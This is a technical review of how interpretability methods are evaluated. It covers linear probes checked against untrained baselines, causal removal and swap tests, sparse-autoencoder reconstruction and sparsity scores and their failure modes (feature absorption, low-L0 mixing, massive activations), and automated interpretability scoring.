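A linear probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, base their argument on an older result about random features. Suppose that each coordinate of a vector is a random function ψ of the image x, fixed in advance and never trained. Any sufficiently smooth quantity z(x), such as an object's position, is a weighted average over all the random functions that could have been drawn:

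z(x) = E_ω[ β(ω) ψ_ω(x) ]

Here ω identifies one random function and β(ω) is its weight. A vector with d coordinates contains a random sample of d of these functions. A linear probe can use the same weights on the sample, much as a pollster estimates a national average from a few thousand people. The expected squared error is at most

K²R² / d

where K is the largest value that a random function can take, and R measures how large the weights have to be. R is bigger for quantities that change abruptly. Doubling the number of coordinates halves the bound, so with enough of them, a linear probe can read almost any smooth quantity from an untrained network.

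### Testing for a main axis

Kutluozen and colleagues therefore test a stronger claim, that the vectors are roughly a linear function of the factors that generated the images, with little other variation. They call this a linear world model, and four quantities help to test it.

**Reverse predictivity** runs the regression backwards and predicts the vector f(x) from the factors z(x):

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − W z(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f‖²

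W and μ are the best-fitting weights and constant. The result is the share of variance in the vectors that a linear function of the factors explains. The ordinary probe's score, forward R², is the share of variance in the factors that the vectors explain.

Reverse R² has a ceiling because r independent factors can explain variation in at most r directions. It can't exceed the share of variance in the r largest principal components, the perpendicular axes along which the vectors vary most. Dividing reverse R² by this ceiling makes encoders easier to compare.

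**Spectral concentration** is the average share of variance that the factors explain in each of the r largest principal components, after rescaling the components to equal variance. It is close to 1 if these components are linear functions of the factors.

**Transfer** means fitting a probe on images in one visual style and testing it on images in another. A probe that relies on details of one style should fail on the other.

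For example, a vector might have ten independent coordinates. Two are an object's horizontal and vertical position, each with a variance of 1, and the other eight are unrelated to position, each with a variance of 3. A linear probe predicts position perfectly, so forward R² is 1. Reverse R² is only 2/26, or 0.08, which is a third of its ceiling of 6/26, or 0.23. Spectral concentration is 0 because both leading axes are unrelated to position.

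Kutluozen and colleagues checked the tests in a simulation with two known factors. Fixed random cosine functions turned the factors into 256 numbers, which a small network turned into a vector. At a width of 1,024, forward R² was about 1 whether or not the network had been trained. Reverse R² was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for one trained to output the factors, and 0.99 for one trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay probably raised reverse R² because reading a factor from a low-variance direction takes large weights, so the penalty favors vectors in which the factors have more variance.

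The other tests were less decisive at this width. The untrained network had a spectral concentration of 0.71, and a probe trained on the middle of the factors' range still explained 89% of the variance outside it.

### Results for trained encoders

The test of real encoders used 10,000 scenes in each of two styles. Every scene has four people and two animals (a dolphin and a turtle in one style, two horses in the other). The factors are the 12 position coordinates of these six figures. The table compares each trained encoder with an untrained copy (trained / untrained). DeiT is a vision transformer trained with labels. The last column is the correlation between predicted and true positions when the probe was trained on the other style.

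| Encoder | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
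| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

Training makes position far more prominent in the transformers, but position still accounts for well under half of the share of variance it could. Position can therefore be decoded with a forward R² of 0.91 without being one of the main things the vector represents. In the larger DINOv3 encoders, position can be decoded more accurately but accounts for less of the variance, perhaps because these encoders represent more of everything else.

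Transfer is less consistent. CLIP scores barely higher than its untrained copy, and the untrained ResNet-50 scores higher than the trained one. Kutluozen and colleagues leave ResNet-50 out of their counts because the untrained copy's normalisation layers were uncalibrated. The correlations also don't reflect errors of scale. After the researchers rescaled the predictions using half of the new style's images, the DINOv3 base encoder explained only 16% of the variance in one direction of transfer and 31% in the other.

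The baseline depends on the probe's settings. With one fixed penalty on the probe's weights, the untrained DINOv3 base encoder had a forward R² of 0.33. Tuning the penalty for each encoder raised this to 0.66. The untrained vectors have much less variance than the trained ones, so the same penalty restricts the probe more. Using the fixed penalty would therefore have exaggerated the benefit of training.

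On simpler images, an untrained encoder can score higher than a trained one. On dSprites, a set of plain shapes on an empty background, reverse R² was 0.61 for the untrained DINOv3 base encoder and 0.09 for the trained one, although the factors could be decoded better from the trained one. Position and size explain much of the pixel variation in such images, so an encoder whose output stays close to the pixels scores well. On 3D Shapes, a similar set, the raw pixels scored 0.84. The ranking also depends on how the evaluator codes the factors. On 3D Shapes, the untrained encoder led by 0.56 when cyclic factors were coded as sines and cosines, but the trained one led by 0.08 when every factor was a plain ordered number.

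Kutluozen and colleagues treat high scores as necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model. Low scores rule out such a model only for the factors tested. All the tests are linear, so an encoder that represents a factor faithfully along a curve will score low. The variance-based tests also undervalue factors that are rarely active.

### Testing whether a model uses the information

A model may ignore a high-variance direction and depend on a low-variance one, so testing whether it uses a direction takes a different kind of experiment. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to predict whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences with past-tense main verbs, so tense couldn't help with the task. Yet in one design a probe recovered tense from the network's vectors with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same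 network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the networks' initial pretrained word vectors. In a related experiment, starting from random word vectors cut the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

Information can also remain decodable after a model has finished using it. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) followed a language model as it evaluated nested true-or-false expressions step by step. Probes could read an intermediate result long after the model had computed it. The paper also measured how few random dimensions were enough to separate the "true" cases from the "false" ones. By this measure, separation was sharpest just before the model wrote the result, then faded, and sharpened again when the next step needed the result. This pattern suggests when the model uses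 a result, but testing that requires changing the vector.

**Removal.** Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property and see whether the model gets worse at its own task. They train a linear probe for the property, take its direction w (scaled to length 1), and delete that direction from every vector h:

h′ = h − (w·h) w

Deleting the probe's direction w = (1, 0) from the representation h = (3, 4) leaves h′ = (0, 4). Researchers repeat this with new probes until none does better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions, since deleting any direction may do damage.

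The table gives their results for BERT's final vectors, in per cent. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
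| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe easily finds phrase boundaries in BERT's vectors, but removing this information doesn't harm word prediction, so the final prediction step evidently doesn't need it. Removing part-of-speech information does far more damage than deleting random directions. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing them means deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions, and deleting any 738 would ruin the vectors.

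The finding about phrase boundaries holds for tests in which BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before any removal. Removing information about phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 points and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. So BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries when the word is hidden.

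**Swapping.** As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, removal tests whether a model needs the information, while inserting it from another input tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, used such a swap to test probes that read people's birth years from Llama-2-7B, a language model. If v is the probe's direction, they change the vector for one person's name by

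Δa = (v·a_other − v·a) v

so that its coordinate along v matches that of another person. If the model uses this direction, the decade it predicts should move towards the other person's.

An ordinary least-squares probe fitted the birth years best, but swapping along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as making no swap. Swapping along the direction of a ridge probe, which penalizes large weights, reduced the error to 7.1. A direction trained to make the swap work reduced it to 6.4.

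The reason is visible in the weight that a probe gives to each principal component:

weight = c / (σ² + λ/n)

where c is the component's covariance with the birth year, σ² its variance and n the number of examples. Suppose one component has c = 1 and σ² = 10, and another, nearly constant, has c = 0.001 and σ² = 0.0001. Without a penalty the weights are 0.1 and 10, so the nearly constant component dominates the probe. With λ/n = 0.01, both weights are about 0.1.

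In Llama, testing on new data exposed the flaw in the unpenalised least-squares probe, whose error rose above the ridge probe's. The same test missed the flaw in a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process. There the unpenalised probe was about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on new data, yet steering along its directions did almost nothing. Emneby and colleagues tested only one full-sized model, and they chose the ridge penalty by its effect on the model, which somewhat favours the ridge probe. But in Llama, least squares found a direction that the model doesn't use, even though the model does use birth year along another one. A failed intervention is therefore evidence about the direction tested and not necessarily about the property.

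A model's output may also depend on only some of the features that a probe uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down a truthfulness probe into latents. The probe was trained on Gemma-2-9B, a language model they had instructed to give false answers. They ranked the latents by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer responded to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 latents. Deleting 16 latents that were high in both rankings flipped 13% of the answers, deleting 16 that were high only in the probe ranking flipped 6%, and deleting 16 random ones flipped 1%.

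Some of this gap is expected, because the shared latents were chosen partly for their influence on the answer. On statements that weren't used to rank the latents, and with larger sets of latents, the figures were 12% and 8.5%. Choosing latents that both aligned with the probe and contributed to its readings on real inputs raised the flip rate to 17.6%, so alignment alone probably selects many latents that rarely fire.

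### When a linear probe fails

A failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent, as the earlier example of two features sharing one number showed. The evaluator may also have tested for the wrong property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes probes on a model trained to play the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move were right 99% of the time. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one answer into the other, but the conversion reverses at every move, so a single linear rule can't perform it.

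Some representations encode a property along a curve. Lee and colleagues cite language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear probe for the day's number, from 1 to 7, does badly because days 7 and 1 are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale. Two linear probes, one for the circle's horizontal coordinate and one for its vertical coordinate, would together recover the day.

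### The least evidence for each claim

| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The property is decodable | Accuracy on new data clearly above that of guessing the commonest label |
| Training made it easier to decode | A shorter description length, or higher accuracy, than for an untrained copy with a separately tuned probe, plus a control task to check for memorising |
| It is a main axis | A large share of the reverse-predictivity ceiling, high spectral concentration and transfer to changed inputs, all well above an untrained copy and for a stated coding of the factors; even this doesn't prove the claim |
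| The model uses it | A change in the model's output, in the predicted direction, after removing or swapping the information, and larger than for the same number of random directions |
| It is absent | Failure of nonlinear as well as linear probes, with ample data and several definitions of the property; even this is only suggestive |

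## Reconstruction and sparsity scores for sparse autoencoders

A probe tests for a property that the evaluator chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder is trained without a list of properties to find, so developers mostly score it on its two training objectives, reproducing the activation closely and keeping few latents active.

### The scores

Variance explained compares the errors of the reconstruction x̂ with those of a very crude guess, the average activation x̄:

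variance explained = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where E is an average over tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an autoencoder that always returns the average scores 0. The fraction on the right is the FVU, so the two scores add up to 1.

This score treats all errors of the same size alike, although the language model may be sensitive to some and indifferent to others. Loss recovered takes the model's sensitivity into account. The evaluator puts x̂ in place of x, runs the rest of the model, and records its loss at predicting the next token:

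loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the untouched model, L_SAE the loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero the loss when zeros replace the activation.

Replacing activations with zeros usually ruins the model, so the denominator is large and the score is inflated. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report the raw losses for several models. For Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, the loss rose from 2.967 to 3.205 when they inserted a reconstruction that explained 98.7% of the variance. If zeros gave a loss of 10, loss recovered would be 97%. But Pythia-1.4B, a model one fifth the size, has a loss of 3.190 on the same text, so inserting the autoencoder raised the loss slightly more than switching to the smaller model would. The rise in loss is easier to interpret than the percentage,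 and evaluators should report it.

Reconstruction improves as more latents are active. In one of Delisle and Tan's experiments on GPT-2, the FVU was 0.83% with 32 active latents, 0.68% with 64 and 0.51% with 128. Doubling the dictionary size at 64 active latents lowered the FVU from 0.68% to 0.59%, so a fair comparison has to hold both L0 and dictionary size fixed. Developers usually train each architecture at several values of L0 and plot error against L0. If the new architecture's curve lies below the old one's, they conclude that the new one is better.

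That conclusion assumes that a closer reconstruction at the same L0 comes from a more accurate dictionary, but the error depends only on x̂. Two dictionaries with entirely different directions get the same variance explained and loss recovered if they return the same x̂.

### Good reconstruction with few true features

Korznikov and colleagues tested this assumption with the artificial data described earlier. Its 3,200 known directions lie in a space of 100 dimensions, and each activation is

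x = Σᵢ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

where fᵢ is a direction, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, and cᵢ is a random strength. On average, 20 features were active. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so its settings matched the data exactly. To measure recovery, the researchers took each true direction and found the most similar direction in the dictionary.

The comparison covered four architectures. TopK keeps the k largest latents for every input. BatchTopK keeps the largest ones across a whole batch, so some inputs keep more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka trains a series of nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the input by itself.

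When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 feature directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Since TopK succeeded on the same data, the features were recoverable, and the other three had learned different dictionaries that reconstructed the data fairly well.

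In the more realistic version, the most common features were active on about 1 input in 16 and the rarest on about 1 in 300,000. This version gave the results reported earlier, with 71% of the variance explained in every case. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three designs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

The objective favours common features because missing a feature adds to the error only when the feature is active. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. An autoencoder could miss all of the rarest half and lose less than 1% of the variance, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to find a rare behaviour.

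This experiment does not justify choosing TopK. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features per input leaves less room for alternative dictionaries, but they found no similar advantage over partly random baselines on real activations. The experiment also used synthetic features that were independent of one another, unlike real features.

Even an autoencoder with the right directions can report the wrong features. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features in two dimensions. The first has its own dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. With true values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is

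x = (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2)

The encoder computes 0.5, 0.2 and −0.2, and ReLU turns the last into 0. The reconstruction, (0.5, 0.2), is perfect, but the strongest feature now looks weaker than the first, and the third is missing. No method could do better from this vector alone, because many pairs of values differ by 0.2. Cui and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when features are so rare that almost no input has two at once.

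### Feature absorption

Training can also favour a wrong dictionary over the correct one, as in the earlier example of three features in a plane. A common case is a specific feature that never occurs without a more general one. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so a dictionary with separate latents for "starts with S" and "short" has to activate both on that word. If the "short" latent also includes the "starts with S" direction, the general latent can stay off there, and one fewer latent is active. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "feature absorption".

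In the simulation, a general feature was active on 25% of inputs and a specific feature on 5%. The specific feature was active only when the general one was. The table shows how many latents each kind of dictionary needs for these two features.

| Dictionary | General feature alone (20% of inputs) | Both features (5%) | Average active | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | 1 latent | 2 latents | 0.30 | 0 |
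| With absorption | 1 latent | 1 latent | 0.25 | 0 |

Absorption also lowers the older penalty on the latents' values. If the dictionary's directions have length 1, the combined latent needs a value of √2 (about 1.41), while two separate latents need values that total 2. An autoencoder trained on this data learned the absorbed version. When the features were independent, the same training recovered every feature.

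Partial overlap can also weaken the general latent. When the specific feature accompanied the general one 95% of the time, the general latent still fired on inputs with both, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

Chanin and colleagues found the "short" case in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 language models. One latent detected words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", but a latent for that word did. The second latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount.

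To check that the model used the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent, the researchers asked it for the first letter of "short" and deleted the latent. The model's preference for the correct letter fell sharply. When they removed only that component beforehand, deleting the rest of the latent had little effect.

They turned this into a measure called the absorption rate:

1. Find the latent or latents that best detect a given first letter.
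2. Find words on which all of these are silent, although a linear probe on the activation identifies the letter.
3. Delete each active latent in turn and see which deletion most harms the model's spelling.
4. Count an absorption if one latent has a much larger effect than any other and its direction is slightly aligned with the probe's.

The rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words the probe gets right. It misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent fires weakly, so it is probably too low. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later position in the text. *Tree SAE* (2026), for example, still uses the test.

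Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common with larger dictionaries and lower L0. An architecture that reaches the same error with fewer active latents may therefore do so through absorption. Loss recovered can't be used to detect this, because absorption leaves x̂ unchanged. It becomes a problem when someone uses a latent as a detector, say for deceptive text, and the latent fails to activate on an arbitrary set of the cases it should detect.

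Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones, does much less harm than absorption because a user can still find the narrower latents and combine them. For example, one Gemma Scope autoencoder has separate latents for capital and lower-case L.

### Too few active latents

Wrong features also score better on the curve when L0 is lower than the number of true features active in the input. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with value 1 when active, and the autoencoder may use only one latent per input. It picks the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the input, then multiplies that direction by the dot product. One dictionary contains both true directions, and another replaces (1, 0) with an even mix of the two, (0.71, 0.71).

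| Input | Share of inputs | Error, true directions | Error, one mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature alone | 20% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second feature alone | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Average error | | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Variance explained | | 40% | 80% |

Both dictionaries have an L0 of 0.7, so the mixed one looks better on a plot. If two latents are allowed to fire on the same input, the true directions reconstruct every input exactly, with an L0 of 1.

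Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, prove a similar result for two features. If the features sometimes occur together and only one latent may fire, the dictionary with the lowest error mixes them. They also show that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum, so training moves away from it.

This happened in their experiments when they started an autoencoder at the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8 on data with five features, of which two were active on average. If one feature tended to occur with the others, the others' latents gained some of its direction. If it tended to occur without them, their latents gained a negative component of its direction, and if there was no correlation, there was no mixing. Negative mixing could be common in language because most topics exclude most others. For instance, a latent for French poetry might contain a small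 negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

A larger simulation had 50 correlated features, with 11 active on average. With an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned all 50. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, but the average squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. A training method that recovered the true features would therefore score worse on reconstruction at that L0. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, although many latents were still correct.

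Raising L0 late in training didn't fully correct the latents an autoencoder had learned while L0 was too low. An autoencoder whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 kept many incorrect latents, while one whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 learned the correct features.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking for it with the average similarity of the dictionary's own directions:

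c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents

If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions become more alike. In the two-feature example, c_dec is 0 for the true dictionary and 0.71 for the mixed one. In the 50-feature simulation, c_dec was lowest at the true L0.

They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. c_dec rose steeply as L0 fell below about 200. On more than 100 classification tasks, probes that used only a few latents were also most accurate at an L0 near 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, which by this evidence is too low.

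The figure of 200 is less certain than the warning about low values. For one layer of Gemma, c_dec was nearly flat over a wide range, and it matched the probe results less closely at high L0. In the earlier study of first letters, single Gemma Scope latents were most accurate with an L0 of 25–50 in the first half of the network and 50–100 in the second. That study used different autoencoders and a narrower task, so the two results don't strictly conflict. The best L0 may well differ between features, since a single setting can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

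### One direction can dominate the score

Suppose that 99% of the variance lies along one direction, and the autoencoder reconstructs that direction perfectly but loses half of the remaining variance. It has lost 0.5% of the total, so variance explained is 99.5%.

Many language models come close to this case. A few coordinates take enormous values at certain tokens, often the first in a text. These massive activations help create attention sinks, tokens that draw the model's attention regardless of their content. The massive activations can also put most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component.

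Delisle and Tan separate the error along this direction from the rest:

FVU = w · FVU_first + (1 − w) · FVU_rest

Here w is the first component's share of the variance. FVU_first is the unexplained fraction along that component, and FVU_rest is the unexplained fraction outside it. In their autoencoders, the first component contributed less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term gives

FVU_rest ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

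In the example above, w is 0.99, so the true error on the rest is 100 times the reported error, or 50% instead of 0.5%. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% for all nine models checked. The table gives percentages for six of them. All the autoencoders used TopK with 64 active latents, on activations from the middle of the network.

| Model | Variance in first component | Variance explained | Remaining variance missed |
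|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.96 | 33.0 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9 | 99.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 99.2 | 25.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2 | 99.1 | 22.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6 | 95.3 | 20.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3 | 93.3 | 21.7 |

The autoencoder for Qwen has the best score in the third column and the worst in the fourth. Its error outside the first component is about 890 times the reported FVU.

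In a failed experiment on GPT-2, the penalty on the latents' values was too strong, and the typical autoencoder had an L0 of 0.05, so no latent fired on most tokens. It still explained 95% of the variance, but none of the variance outside the first component.

The value of w is the same for two dictionaries on the same model, layer and text. If both reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, the ordinary score still ranks them correctly, although it makes large differences look tiny. The ranking can be wrong if they reconstruct that component with different accuracy. On Qwen, Delisle and Tan tried whitening, which rescales the activations before training so that all directions have roughly equal variance. Whitening cut the error outside the first component by 39% but raised the total error to 2.4 times its former value, so anyone judging by variance explained alone would have rejected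 it.

The researchers trained these autoencoders on just 5 million tokens, so they also examined public ones. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, the error outside the first component was typically 2–5% higher than the reported error. It was about twice as high as the reported error for Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 times as high for Qwen Scope.

How the data were prepared explains much of this difference. The developers of Qwen Scope discard activations of extreme size before training. When Delisle and Tan did the same, removing about 0.8% of activations, the factor for Qwen Scope dropped to about 1.03. OpenAI's autoencoders rescale each activation first. The factor for one of them was 1.03 on the rescaled activations but 10.9 on the original ones. An FVU is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states which tokens were included and how the activations were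 scaled.

The problem also affects image encoders. In a middle layer of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, the first principal component holds 96% of the variance of the patch vectors. Autoencoders on these vectors left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34% of the variance outside that component. Adding registers, extra tokens that take over the role of the extreme patches, reduced the component's share to about 4% and nearly eliminated the difference between the two error rates.

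### Unstable "important" latents

Massive activations also distort a common way of finding the latents that matter most. The evaluator sets each latent to zero in turn, measures how much the language model's loss rises, and ranks the latents by the increase. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries with different random seeds and checked whether the top latents reappeared. They counted a latent as shared if the other dictionary had a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7.

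| Model | Shared, whole dictionary | Shared, top 50 | Shared, top 50 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. In the two Gemma models, where the first component is less dominant, the top latents were more stable than average.

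The instability arises because an autoencoder can build the same direction from many different sets of latents. To reconstruct the vector (1, 0), it could use one latent pointing along (1, 0), or two latents with directions (0.26, 0.97) and (0.26, −0.97), each with a value of 1.93. Once multiplied by that value, their first coordinates add up to 1 and their second coordinates cancel. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the cancelling parts can point almost anywhere, so each training run finds a different set.

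This also explains why the latents look important. Deleting one of the pair leaves the other's second coordinate uncancelled, and the squared error rises from 0 to 3.7. Deleting both gives an error of only 1. So a large effect can come from breaking a cancellation. In four models, Delisle and Tan deleted only the parts of the top latents that lie outside the first component, which leaves that component's reconstruction intact. This reproduced 88–100% of the average rise in loss.

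TopK allows such pairs because it limits how many latents fire but not how large their values are. The single aligned latent in the example has a value of 1, while the pair's values add up to 3.9. Adding a small penalty on the values raised the shared portion of GPT-2's top 50 from 6% to 95% while changing L0 and the reconstruction error by less than 1%. Autoencoders with the older ReLU design, which always includes this penalty, had shared portions of 95–100% in every model tested.

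### Taking the dominant direction out

To correct this, Delisle and Tan recommend removing the first component before training, using the same subtraction that amnesic probing uses to delete a probe's direction. If v is a unit vector in the component's direction and x is an activation with the average subtracted, the removed part is (v·x) v. The evaluator adds this part back to the reconstruction before passing the result to the language model. The model keeps the signal it needs for attention sinks, and the autoencoder can use all its latents to represent the rest of the activation.

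On Qwen, this cut the error outside the first component by 34% and the rise in the model's loss by 44%. In the other models, error fell by 1–5% and the rise in loss by 1–11%. Part of the gain comes from the extra number, v·x, that the corrected version stores alongside its 64 latents. With 63 latents plus v·x, Qwen kept 99% of its improvement in error and three other models kept 68–80%.

For an existing autoencoder, an evaluator can drop from the ranking every latent whose squared cosine similarity with v is at least 0.01. This removed 1–4% of the latents, and 77–96% of the new top 50 recurred in other runs. Excluding the first token of each text can also help. It reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen.

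The corrected rankings also did better in three models when Delisle and Tan tested whether the latents control behaviour. They took five latents from the top 50 of each ranking and copied their values from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse. They counted the edit as successful if the model switched between "is" and "are", and if copying from a sentence that differed only in another noun did not change the verb. With latents from the ordinary ranking, the edit never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. When they left out the aligned latents, it worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, it worked about 64% of the time under every ranking, and in Pythia-160M it never worked.

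The correction did not make dictionaries as a whole more reproducible. Between 44% and 68% of all latents recurred in another run after the correction, about the same share as before.

### When the scores are useful

Reconstruction scores are easy to compute because they need no labelled examples and no second language model as a judge. They also vary little between training runs. For one architecture on Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues report a variance explained of 0.852 with a standard deviation of 0.001 over three seeds, compared with standard deviations of 0.026 for a probing score and 0.049 for a score based on editing the model's answers. Variance explained was also significantly higher for trained autoencoders than for partly random ones in all 30 comparisons, which was not true of either of the other two scores. Training therefore improves what variance explained measures, although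 that is not the recovery of features.

The scores are good for detecting failed training. One of the Qwen runs by Delisle and Tan had an FVU of about 2.4 outside the first component, more than twice the error of always guessing the average. The scores can also show that a dictionary describes real structure. Outside the first component, GPT-2's autoencoder left 14% of the variance unexplained, compared with 36% when using the best 64 principal components for each token.

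A poor reconstruction score rules out some uses even if the dictionary looks good. If the reconstruction misses a third of the variance outside the dominant direction, an explanation of the model based on the latents leaves out whatever that third contains. Researchers who study the effect of single latents often add the reconstruction error back, as Chanin and colleagues did, so that the model behaves normally. This is reasonable for testing one latent, but the model can then rely on information that no latent represents. An autoencoder meant to replace the activation altogether should cause only a small rise in loss, measured in nats, and have a low FVU after any dominant direction is removed.

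The curve is most trustworthy for choosing between two architectures when L0 is high enough that a dictionary of the true features could score best. An evaluator can compute c_dec for each dictionary and disregard the part of the curve where c_dec rises steeply as L0 falls. If one architecture is better only in that part, its advantage may come from mixing features. If the advantage remains at higher L0, the next step is to compare absorption rates, since absorption improves sparsity without changing the error.

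## Interpretability scores tested against random baselines and repeated training

Reconstruction error and L0 measure a whole dictionary, so they can't show whether any single latent has a meaning a person could use. Developers also score latents one at a time, usually with a language model as the judge.

### The automated interpretability score

Korznikov and colleagues used a typical version of the procedure:

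1. Pick 200 latents at random, leaving out any that fire less often than once in a million.
2. Run text through the model and collect up to 15 passages on which the latent fires most strongly.
3. Ask a language model for a short description of what these passages have in common, such as "sentiment terms".
4. Assemble 100 test passages. The latent fires on 50 of them, at varying strengths, and is silent on the other 50, which are random.
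5. Give the description and the test passages to a second copy of the language model, which predicts where the latent fires.
6. Compute the share of correct predictions. Guessing gives 0.5.

This version is called detection. In a variant called fuzzing, the model sees a passage with some words marked and judges whether those words fit the description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with a latent for the "tight end" position in American football. The right answer is yes if the marked words are "tight end" and no if they are "about" and "men". In simulation, an older variant that takes more compute, the model predicts how strongly the latent fires on each word, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

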